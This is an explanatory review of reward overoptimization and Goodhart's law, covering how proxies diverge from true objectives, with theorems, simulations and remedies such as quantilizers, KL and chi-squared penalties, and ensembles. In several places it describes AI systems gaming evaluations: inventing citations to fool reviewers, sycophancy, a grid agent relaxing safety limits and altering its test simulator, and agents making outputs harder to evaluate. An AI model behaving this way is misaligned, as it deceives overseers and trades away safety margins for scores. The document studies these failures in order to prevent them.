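Suppose the correlation r between the proxy and the true value is 0.9 and the proxy scores are normal. Best-of-10 then raises the proxy score by 1.54 and the true value by at least 0.71. For best-of-50, the guaranteed gain in true value is only 0.11, and by 60 draws the correlation no longer guarantees any gain. The true value may still keep rising well past 60 draws, as it does when errors are normal and independent.

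Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments, including a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true objective was short commutes and the proxy was average speed, which are correlated in ordinary traffic. The optimized cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation in ordinary traffic gave no evidence about what would happen when cars did. In all five environments, optimizing the proxy without restraint left the true reward below that of the reference policy. Adding a suitable penalty for reaching situations that are rare under the reference policy raised the true reward above the reference policy's in all five.

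### Is this only the selection of errors again?

The extrapolation view adds to the first explanation the claim that the proxy's large errors are far from the inputs that people checked. The two explanations overlap because any proxy score equals the true value plus an error, so a search that leaves the checked inputs and does badly has, by definition, selected outputs with large errors. The same algebra applies to the circle and to answer length. But if errors can depend on the output in any way, selection can produce any curve, so the first explanation predicts nothing until someone specifies where the errors are. The extrapolation view's claim about their location could be false. Adversarial examples, which are ordinary inputs with tiny changes that cause a model to misjudge them, appear to be a counterexample.

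*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that selecting for plain noise should not count as Goodhart's law, because the law is about measures that stop working. A noisy proxy was imperfect from the beginning and is no worse as a measure at the top of its range.

The two explanations predict different curves if the errors in the first are independent of quality. In that case, the gap between proxy and true value appears as soon as selection begins, and the true value never falls below the reference policy's average. With extrapolation, the gap can be negligible until the search leaves the familiar range, after which the true value can fall without limit, as it does in the answer-length example. Gao and colleagues think extrapolation mainly caused the fall in their gold scores, though they acknowledge that some kinds of noise could also cause one. The results from Laidlaw and colleagues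 are harder to attribute to independent noise, because the true reward dropped well below its starting level. In their language model environment, it fell from 16.4 to 9.2. However, errors concentrated on bad outputs could produce the same drop without extrapolation, so the shape of the curve isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

New labels provide a better test. If the errors are random noise in the scores, new labels should be about equally useful whichever outputs they cover. If the proxy has extrapolated badly, labels for the optimized policy's outputs should be far more useful than the same number for ordinary outputs.

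Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward after reinforcement learning with the formula d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. They interpret β as mostly the effect of extrapolation and think noise lowers α. If developers cover the same distance in k equal rounds and retrain the reward model on new data before each one, the formula gives an extra βd log k of gold reward, while the loss due to noise stays the same. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that α and β stay constant from round to round, and did not test it.

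Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran an experiment of this kind with a 410-million-parameter language model and a much larger reward model as the gold standard. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on 1,000 prompts using the latest policy's answers, trained a new proxy on them and optimized against it. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. In the fourth, it stayed positive at similar divergences, even when the proxy was trained only on the newest 1,000 prompts and the policy restarted from the reference. In that case, the proxy had the same amount of data as in the first round, but a later policy had written the answers. This is good evidence for the extrapolation explanation, at least in small models. Combining the data from all the rounds worked best,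 so the amount of data mattered too.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores during training. In every round, the mismatch grew again at high KL divergence, after the policy's answers had stopped resembling those in the latest data. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

More data from the reference policy may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that if a reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, the best fit to the reference policy's answers is generally not the best fit to the optimized policy's, even with unlimited data. In the answer-length example, the best line for answers of 100 to 300 words has a slope of 1.33, but for answers spread evenly around 600 words the best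 line is flat. The paper proposes retraining the reward model on the old comparisons, with more weight on those whose answers the optimized policy is more likely to produce. This improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks without any new labels. Reweighting is still limited by what the old data contain. If no training answer is longer than 300 words, putting nearly all the weight on the longest ones lowers the slope only to about 1, and the line still gives longer answers higher scores at every length.

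## Third explanation: the proxy omits something that competes for the same resources

A school has a fixed number of hours in the week, so extra practice for the state test takes time from something else, and the test score gives the school no reason to protect whatever it cuts. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the general point in an online discussion, quoted in *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result can be very bad.

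This explanation needs neither noise nor extrapolation. The proxy may measure its own part of the true objective perfectly on every input.

### Two goods and a fixed supply

Suppose two goods, a and b, share 8 units of a resource. The true value is √a + √b, but the proxy counts only √a. Each good starts with 1 unit, leaving 6 to allocate.

| Stage | a | b | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
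| Start | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| All spare units go to a | 7 | 1 | 2.65 | 3.65 |
| Half of b's unit goes to a | 7.5 | 0.5 | 2.74 | 3.45 |
| The rest of b's unit goes to a | 8 | 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

While there are spare resources, a can increase without reducing b, so the proxy and the true value rise by the same amount. Once they run out, every unit added to a comes out of b, which is already small. At a = 7 and b = 1, a small transfer raises √a by 0.19 per unit and lowers √b by 0.50 per unit. An even split would have given a true value of 4.

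The example also shows why such a proxy can look good on typical inputs. If ordinary states split resources about evenly between the two goods and differ mainly in the total amount used, a and b rise and fall together, and √a predicts the true value almost perfectly. More of one good means less of the other only when the resources are fully used.

The final true value, 2.83, is still higher than the starting value of 2. If b had started with 4 units and a with 1, the true value would have risen from 3 to 4 and then fallen to 2.83, below its starting value.

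### When the loss has no limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) generalizes this to any number of goods, which it calls attributes. People want more of each attribute, but limited resources rule out some combinations, and each attribute has a minimum value. The designer can include only some of the attributes in the proxy. The optimizer can take any route, as long as it eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

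They first prove that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the optimizer could reduce it slightly, give the freed resources to an attribute the proxy counts, and score higher.

That need not be a disaster, as the two goods show. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which true utility is certain to end below any level one cares to name:

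- For every level of utility, the states that are feasible and at least that good form a compact set, which roughly means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

This is because, even at the feasible state with the highest proxy score among those that reach a given level of utility, the optimizer can still take resources from an omitted attribute to raise one that the proxy counts. The states with the highest proxy scores overall therefore fall below that level of utility. Diminishing returns are the usual reason the first condition holds. As an attribute grows, each further unit of resources put into it adds less utility, eventually almost none.

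Replacing the square roots with natural logarithms shows how much the floor on b matters. The true value, log a + log b, then starts at 0 and reaches 1.95 when the slack runs out. It ends at −2.53 if b can fall to 0.01, and at −11.7 if b can fall to one millionth.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the last two are hard to measure, so the proxy counts only the first two. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. In the simulation, utility rose, levelled off and then fell. It ended below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy counted. With these formulas, the best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a utility of 20. The proxy's optimum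 gives two attributes 7.07 each and the other two 0, for a utility of 14.1.

### Objections to the conditions

Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it can hold even when optimizing the proxy does no net harm. In one of his examples, true utility rises from 4 to about 4.25 because the omitted feature reaches its floor before the losses outweigh the gains. The theorem applies only when the floor is low enough, which may not be the case in practice.

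The condition is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. If there is a worst possible outcome, then at that level of utility every feasible state qualifies, and the set is no longer compact. The same failure can still occur with such functions. Neth shows this by passing the utility in his own example through an S-shaped function that keeps it between 0 and 1. The ranking of states doesn't change, so optimizing the proxy leads to the same poor state as before.

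Some omissions are harmless. Suppose the true utility is x + 2y, the two features share a fixed supply of resources, and the proxy counts only y. The proxy and the true utility then have the same optimum, because y is always the better use of resources. Neth therefore suggests asking whether the best feasible states leave any resources for the omitted features. If they do, the proxy's optimum cannot be the best state. Even then, true utility may never fall on the way to the proxy's optimum if the omitted features started near their minimum values.

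### Protecting or updating what the proxy omits

One of the two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse is to require the optimizer to leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain. In the example with two goods, this requirement stops the process at 3.65. However, it is difficult to protect a long list of attributes that nobody has written down.

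The other remedy is to change the proxy as conditions change, so that it always counts the attributes on which another unit of resources would do the most good. When a has 7 units and b has 1, that attribute is b, so an optimizer following the new proxy would move units from a back to b, and the true value would rise until the split was even. This improvement is guaranteed only if the optimizer doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for people to keep updating the proxy. If the optimizer might destroy a lot of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

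Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that designers routinely cannot write the complete objective that would avoid this problem. They compare objectives to contracts, which are incomplete because nobody can foresee and write down every case, courts cannot enforce some terms at a reasonable cost, and the parties expect to learn more and renegotiate.

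### Effort that nobody evaluates

The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that the same problem arises in employment, where workers with several tasks shift effort towards those their employer can measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the 1991 model to AI systems. They argue that reward hacking (gaining a high proxy score through behaviour that does not serve the true objective) is a structural result of limited evaluation, not a bug that developers can fix.

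In their model, an AI agent divides a limited amount of effort among many dimensions of quality, only some of which anyone evaluates. Its behaviour follows partly from the evaluation, with weight λ, and partly from its own internalized version of the designer's objective, with weight 1 − λ. If the designer gives a dimension weight w and the evaluation gives it weight r, the agent acts as if the weight were

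λr + (1 − λ)w if someone evaluates the dimension, and (1 − λ)w if nobody does.

Dividing this by w gives what they call the distortion index. It is lowest, at 1 − λ, for the dimensions that nobody evaluates, so the agent puts less effort into them than it would under the ideal allocation. If the agent divides all 8 units between the two goods and the evaluation covers only a, b gets 1.6 units at λ = 0.5, for a true value of 3.79, and 0.08 units at λ = 0.9, for a true value of 3.10.

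The index also covers dimensions that an evaluation overrates. Wang and Huang's example is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. If raters can't tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one, the reward overrates satisfaction relative to accuracy, and the agent puts too much effort into pleasing users.

This theorem compares the agent with an ideal one and does not predict a turning point. If λ stays fixed and the agent has more effort to spend, it spends more on every dimension and the true value rises. Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent would start putting effort into making its output harder to evaluate, and the true value could then fall. They give only a partial argument for this.

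They also argue that hacking gets worse without bound as agents gain more tools. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking, so if every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluation budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools will cover a shrinking share of these dimensions.

Wang and Huang's assumptions imply that coverage falls, but not that the harm grows. Suppose all dimensions are equally important, effort has square-root returns, λ is 0.5 and the evaluation gives the dimensions it covers their correct weights. The true value is then 5.7% below the ideal when a third of the dimensions are covered, but only 0.5% below when 1% are, because an agent with almost nothing evaluated falls back on its internalized objective, which is correct in this model. The harm does grow if the evaluation's total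 weight stays the same but is concentrated on fewer dimensions. They also acknowledge that the distortion is weaker when the same effort improves several dimensions, for example by making an answer both accurate and coherent.

### Following the walls of a polytope

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric version of the explanation. It describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation, counting later steps for less. When there are finitely many situations and actions, the achievable frequencies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents. A policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in this space, and the angle between the proxy's and the true reward's directions measures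 how much they disagree.

A simple case has two activities, x and y, with x + y at most 8. The true reward is x + 2y and the proxy is 2x + y, so the angle between them is 37 degrees. Training starts at x = y = 1 and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| Stage | x | y | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reaches the wall x + y = 8 | 5 | 3 | 13 | 11 |
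| Slides along the wall to the corner | 8 | 0 | 16 | 8 |

Inside the shape, the policy moves straight in the proxy's direction, and the true reward rises as long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a wall, it has to turn and follow the surface, and the true reward may fall in the new direction. Each further wall it reaches forces another turn. The interior corresponds to slack and the walls to the limits on resources, but both rewards here are linear, so the true reward can start to fall without diminishing returns.

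*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that if two reward functions rank policies differently and neither is constant, some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Leaving terms out to simplify a reward usually does not prevent this. Such a change always exists because, given two different directions in space, it is possible to move forward along one and backward along the other, but training may not make that change.

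To find out how often training on a proxy eventually lowers the true reward, Karwowski and colleagues ran simulations in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, blended them to create proxies at various distances from the true reward, and increased the optimization pressure step by step. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then dropped. Drops were less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was small.

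The figure shows that turning points are common even in very simple settings, though most of these proxies had none. It is not an estimate of how common they are among proxies in use, because it counts drops of any size and depends on how the researchers generated the environments and rewards. People who design rewards also don't choose them at random.

### Stopping at the right wall

The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop optimizing. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is at most θ, the rule is to stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its maximum. Below that rate, the policy is moving so nearly at right angles to the proxy's direction that the true reward could already be falling. In the example, the proxy rises by 2.24 per unit of distance before the wall and by 0.71 along it, so the ratio falls from 1 to 0.32. The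 sine of 37 degrees is 0.60, so a designer who knows that the angle is at most 37 degrees stops at the wall, with a true reward of 11. One who wrongly believes that it is under 18 degrees continues to the corner and ends with 8.

In the simulations, Karwowski and colleagues knew the angle, and the rule prevented every drop. But it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, and lost less when the angle was small. The loss occurs because the rule stops optimisation as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even though most would still be rising. In practice, designers would have to estimate the angle, for example by asking experts to judge a sample of behaviour, and an estimate that is too low removes the guarantee.

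### Proxies that leave nothing out

The proxy 2x + y counted both activities and failed only because it undervalued y. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. If the feasible combinations of attributes are bounded, then every combination in which no attribute can increase unless another decreases is the only optimum of some proxy that rewards every attribute. In one of their examples, a restaurant's AI agent values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it may still sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. Omission is thus an extreme case of giving something too little weight. A proxy that rewards every attribute at least wastes nothing, because at its optimum no attribute can increase unless another decreases.

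Another of their theorems is about testing and does not depend on competition for resources. Suppose a test requires a proxy to match the true value to within some tolerance, except on a small share of states. For any tolerance and share, however small, some proxy passes the test but has its only optimum at the worst possible state. One such proxy is the true value function with a spike added at the worst state, thin enough to pass the test, and the proxy that is right 99.9% of the time has the same flaw.

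The simplest case is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. If the test allows one wrong answer in four, the agent may give the crash its highest score. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and a single wrong answer could still be enough for the agent to score a crash highest.

Cross and colleagues say they prove only that such proxies exist. They call the spiked function unnatural and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible proxy. Assuming that simpler functions are more likely doesn't settle this, because, as Cross points out in *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, an informal summary of the work, changing the definition of simplicity can make the probability of catastrophe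 as large or small as one likes. A stronger test would ensure that the proxy is within 0.05 of the true value on every state, so optimizing it would give a true value at most 0.1 below the maximum. Cross doubts that anyone could guarantee this, because a larger error in one small region is enough to violate this bound.

### How much a safe objective would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the stronger claim that almost any fixed objective that judges only outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. It defines an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen safety threshold between two baselines, the contemporary value and the primordial value. The contemporary value is the best a designer can expect from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or people's preferences.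 In practice, this is roughly the value of leaving things as they are. The primordial value is what the designer can expect when a highly capable agent optimizes a reward function that contains no information about those preferences.

In one of their examples, a coding agent manages an electricity grid's software. Random changes to the code would probably do little harm, because people would reject them. A capable agent rewarded for avoiding outages and passing simulated tests could relax the limits that trigger protective shutdowns and then modify the simulator. It would trade away a safety margin that the objective doesn't count, much as optimizing a structure for low weight can reduce its safety margin.

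Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about people's preferences that the proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × KL(v ‖ m).

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. The second factor is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and m, where v is the safety threshold and m is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. It reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because the designer writes the objective before anyone knows which outcomes are achievable, so the objective must rank many alternatives correctly.

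If v is 0.5 and m is one in a million, the second factor is about 9 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 9 billion bits, or about 1.1 gigabytes. That is a lot to collect through human ratings. Developers train language models on much more text than that, but only some of it is about what people want.

Marklund and colleagues reach a much larger total of millions or billions of terabytes by supposing that a single outcome could take terabytes to specify. However, a designer only has to distinguish safe outcomes from unsafe ones, which takes few bits unless safe outcomes are extremely rare. With v at 0.5, the second factor would reach one terabyte only if m were about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

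The argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that nearly all outcomes are close to worthless. This is plausible for an agent that can rearrange the physical world, since people can live in very few of the possible arrangements. The assumption matters less for a system that can only write text. Most random strings are worthless, but so is the output of a policy that knows nothing. The two baselines are therefore close together, which leaves little room for catastrophe in this sense.

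The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome can't be used to predict the value of any other, whereas real reward models are useful because they generalize. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to outcomes that fall into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same value and the values of different groups are unrelated. The factor 1/p then depends on how easily the agent can reach a group. They assume that all the outcomes in a group are achievable in the same environments, and argue that the factor could then remain enormous. But if a group is as broad as "the power stays on and nobody gets hurt", a capable agent can nearly always reach some outcome in it, and the factor shrinks to about 1.

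Limiting the agent's capability can make even a crude objective useful. Marklund and colleagues model the limit as a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to policies chosen without information. They prove that if some of those policies turn out better than others, then however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy, optimized to some degree, does better than the contemporary value. They call this Goldilocks' law. The theorem does not give a way to find the right limit, and the guaranteed improvement may be very small.

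## The contrary view: divergence can be avoided

The three explanations describe how an imperfect proxy can mislead a search, but none implies that every imperfect proxy will. In Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, for example, the true reward rose and then dropped in only 19.3% of cases. The argument that divergence can be avoided depends partly on where a proxy's errors lie and partly on how a system uses the proxy's scores.

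### Errors that leave the ranking unchanged

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so errors that leave the order unchanged don't affect which output it picks. For example, if the proxy score is the square of a true value between 0 and 1, an output worth 0.5 scores only 0.25, but a worse output never scores higher than a better one.

When a search compares policies by their average scores, a proxy that ranks every output correctly can still rank the policies wrongly. Suppose one policy always produces outputs worth 0.6, and another produces outputs worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first has the higher average true value (0.6 against 0.5), but a proxy that squares the true value gives it the lower average score (0.36 against 0.5). The size of the scores also matters if training includes a KL penalty. As *Reward Bias Substitution* notes, multiplying every score by a constant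 has the same effect as dividing the penalty's weight by that constant, so inflated scores move the policy further than the developer intended.

A proxy may also rank some outputs wrongly without doing harm. Wahi points out that one method can move far from the reference policy in a direction where the scorer stays accurate, while another can barely move and still concentrate on a nearby flaw in the scorer.

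### Four regimes

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible results of best-of-n and similar methods into four regimes: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and immediate decline. Which one occurs depends on how the true value changes from the bottom of the proxy's ranking to the top. In the invented examples below, the true value moves in straight lines between 0 and 1.

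| True value from the lowest proxy score to the highest | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Rises to the 90th percentile, then falls | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Falls to the 90th percentile, then rises | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Rises to the 10th percentile, then falls | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish the regimes by whether the true value is rising or falling at each end of the ranking. The top end determines what happens when n is very large, because best-of-n then returns only outputs from the very top. But the bottom end is a poor guide to the effect of the first few draws, which depends on the whole ranking. For example, the true value rises at the bottom and falls at the top in both the second and last rows, so their rule puts both in the same regime, yet in the last row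 even a second draw does harm.

### More than one turning point

The same paper has a theorem that for any bounded true reward, the curve either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, but the theorem is false as stated. If it were true, tuning would be much easier, because a developer who found a peak would know it was the only one.

Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs in the bottom half of the proxy's ranking, for those between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and for the top 0.01%. All other outputs are worth 0. The average true reward under best-of-n is then

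0.5ⁿ + (0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ) + (1 − 0.9999ⁿ).

| n | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 |

The average approaches 1 as n grows further, so the curve changes direction three times. Replacing the sudden jumps in true reward with steep slopes would hardly change these figures.

The proof uses a theorem that the average of a fixed function over a family of distributions cannot change sign more often than the function does. But Khalaf and colleagues apply it to the true reward multiplied by a term that changes with n, so the function is not fixed. Applied to the true reward alone, the theorem shows that the best-of-n curve crosses any level no more often than the true reward does across the proxy's ranking. In the counterexample, both cross 0.5 four times. If the true reward has at most one peak or trough across the ranking, the best-of-n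 curve has at most one turning point.

A proxy could easily meet that condition if its only flaw is at the top of its range, but it may not if it has several unrelated flaws, some common and some rare. In the counterexample, a developer who tested up to n = 30 would see a fall and then a strong recovery, with no sign of the later collapse.

### Systems that do not maximize the proxy

Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every output is equally likely to be picked, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 answers from a small language model, using a proxy that matched the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relation. When the reversal affected the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n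 from around n = 50 onwards. HedgeTune, their method for finding that λ, requires a sample of answers with known true rewards.

Some alignment researchers argue that a capable system does not need a standard that can withstand a determined search. They distinguish a system that aims at high ratings from one that uses imperfect judgement to pursue the thing being rated. If an AI system that writes encyclopedia articles discovers that a certain kind of invented citation fools its reviewers, it has a reason to invent citations if it aims at the highest possible rating, but not if it aims at accuracy. The second system's judgement of accuracy will have flaws too, but looking for articles that exploit them would not serve its aim, and it has reason to avoid lines of thought that it expects to mislead it.

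This argument is about how a trained system makes decisions. It gives no reason to expect that divergence will be avoided when a separate program picks the highest-scoring output, as in best-of-n sampling, whatever the system that wrote the outputs was aiming at.

Critics reply that training is itself a strong form of selection. If reviewers failed to notice invented citations and rewarded them, the system may have learned to aim for articles that look well sourced, and a more capable system would pursue that aim more effectively. Considering only a few plans doesn't help either, unless the process that proposes them is safe. Defenders answer that a system's aims can be slightly wrong without disaster, whereas a single overrated plan is enough to ruin a search for the highest rating. The two sides therefore disagree about which errors training is likely to produce. A system could still write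 good articles if it cared a little too much about citation style, but it might not if it cared about the appearance of accuracy.

### Quantilizers

In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed limiting the search with a quantilizer (summarized in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by proxy score and picks one at random from the top share q. The base distribution might be the actions a person would be likely to take or, for a language model, the reference policy. A developer could approximate a 10% quantilizer by drawing 1,000 outputs from the reference policy and choosing at random among the 100 with the highest scores.

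The guarantee follows from the definition. Each action in the top share becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action gets probability zero. No action's probability therefore rises by more than a factor of 1/q, so for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

The expected harm from a 10% quantilizer is at most 10 times that from the base distribution, and from a 1% quantilizer at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is or which actions cause it.

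The proxy that is right 99.9% of the time shows how this works, because its worthless outputs are always in the top share.

| Share kept | Worthless outputs | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 1% | 0.94 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

Here the share of worthless outputs grows exactly as fast as the bound allows. Best-of-10 also makes no output more than ten times as likely and returns a worthless output 1% of the time. But its average true value is lower, at 0.90, because a quantilizer has the highest average proxy score of any policy under the same limit.

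The bound is useful only if serious harm is rare enough under the base distribution. If a typical human action has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, a 1% quantilizer's chance is at most one in ten million per action. But if one action in a hundred is seriously harmful, the bound for a 1% quantilizer is useless because it allows a probability of up to 100%. The factors also multiply when a quantilizer makes a new choice at each step. Over ten steps, a 10% quantilizer can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

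*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on what the proxy leaves out. It holds if the omitted effects can only be harmful and their average harm under the base distribution has a known limit. If instead the harm from any single action has a low enough limit, choosing the action with the highest proxy score has a better guarantee. If the omitted effects can be hugely good as well as hugely bad, a quantilizer has no guarantee, because the good effects might all belong to low-scoring actions and the bad ones to high-scoring actions. These effects would cancel out under the base distribution, but the quantilizer would keep only the bad ones. Imitating the base distribution is then the only safe option. Carey considered it an open question whether any important real task fits the first case.

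### Limiting chi-squared divergence instead of KL

A proxy's correlation with the true objective can also provide a guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as what happens when a proxy correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimizing it yields less true reward than that policy does. By this definition, if true reward peaks and then falls during optimization but stays above its starting point, the result is overoptimization but not reward hacking.

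The lower bound on the true gain follows from splitting the proxy into two parts. The proxy score and the true reward are both measured in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and r is their correlation. The proxy score equals r times the true reward plus a remainder, which is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that a new policy can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, equal to the coverage measure C minus 1. Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

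A limit on KL divergence gives no similar guarantee, as Kwa and colleagues' theorem about heavy-tailed scores implies. In an example like theirs, raising the probability of the million-point output to 0.001 produces a KL divergence of only about 0.01 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100, so a modest limit on chi-squared divergence would prevent the increase.

However, the guarantee depends on knowing r, and rare errors make r hard to measure. The million-point output alone would give the proxy's scores a standard deviation of about 100. Ordinary outputs score in single digits, so the proxy's correlation with true value would be close to zero. A developer who measured it on 10,000 ordinary outputs would almost certainly miss the million-point output and could find a high correlation.

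The theorem also doesn't guarantee any improvement, because the best value of the bound may be zero, which the reference policy already achieves. In the experiments, the improvement varied a lot. The table compares results, in thousands, from simulations of diabetes treatment and a pandemic. The diabetes proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health, and the pandemic proxy omitted the political downsides of some decisions.

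| Policy | Diabetes, true reward | Pandemic, true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −12.3 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.6 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty | −47.6 | −10.7 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −2.7 |

In the diabetes simulator, the penalty achieved most of the gain available from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulator it achieved only about a sixth.

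These penalties applied to the situations a policy reaches. Penalizing changes in each decision, as developers usually do with language models, gave little or no improvement over the reference policy in these two environments. In the diabetes simulator, slightly smaller doses of insulin at each step added up to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalizing situations and penalizing decisions are equivalent. The chi-squared penalty reached a true reward of 16.94 in that setting, compared with 16.81 for a KL penalty and 16.37 for the reference policy. The difference between the two penalties is small compared with the variation between KL runs.

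All these results use the penalty weight that gave the most true reward, which developers could not identify without measuring the true reward. The theorem suggests a weight, √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy's scores, but calculating it again requires knowing r.

### Retraining and ensembles

Developers can also repair the proxy as optimization exposes its errors. In a four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, this reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. But their labels came from the gold reward model. If human raters made the same mistake in every round, each new proxy would learn it.

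An ensemble combines several reward models, for example by using the lowest of their scores, so that a bad output scores well only if every model overrates it. Suppose a second scorer ranks good outputs perfectly and catches nine in ten of the worthless outputs that the 99.9% proxy overrates. Worthless outputs that both scorers overrate then make up 0.01% of the total. Under best-of-n, the turning point moves from n = 31 to about n = 100, and the average true value drops to 0.37 at n = 10,000 instead of n = 1,000. The improvement depends on how many mistakes the scorers share, and models trained on the same data are likely to share many. If the second scorer caught none of the worthless outputs, the ensemble would be no better than the first scorer alone. Khalaf and colleagues describe ensembles as one of several remedies that researchers have tried with varying success.

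### When removing one bias shifts the pressure to another

Developers often repair a reward model by correcting a known bias, such as a preference for long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that this can redirect optimization towards another feature that the proxy also overrates. Its main experiment used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter language model against a larger reward model, with four runs that included a length penalty and four that did not.

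| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, and the model's tendency to give in to users showed no statistically significant change. Without the length penalty, trivia accuracy and confidence stayed where they were before training, so the penalty caused the decline. It's less clear that optimization pressure moved from length to confidence. The paper notes that a length penalty discourages hedging, and short answers have less room for caveats or for working something out, so answers could become more confident and less accurate even if the reward model didn't favour confidence.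 For a developer who wanted shorter answers, the harm is the same under either explanation.

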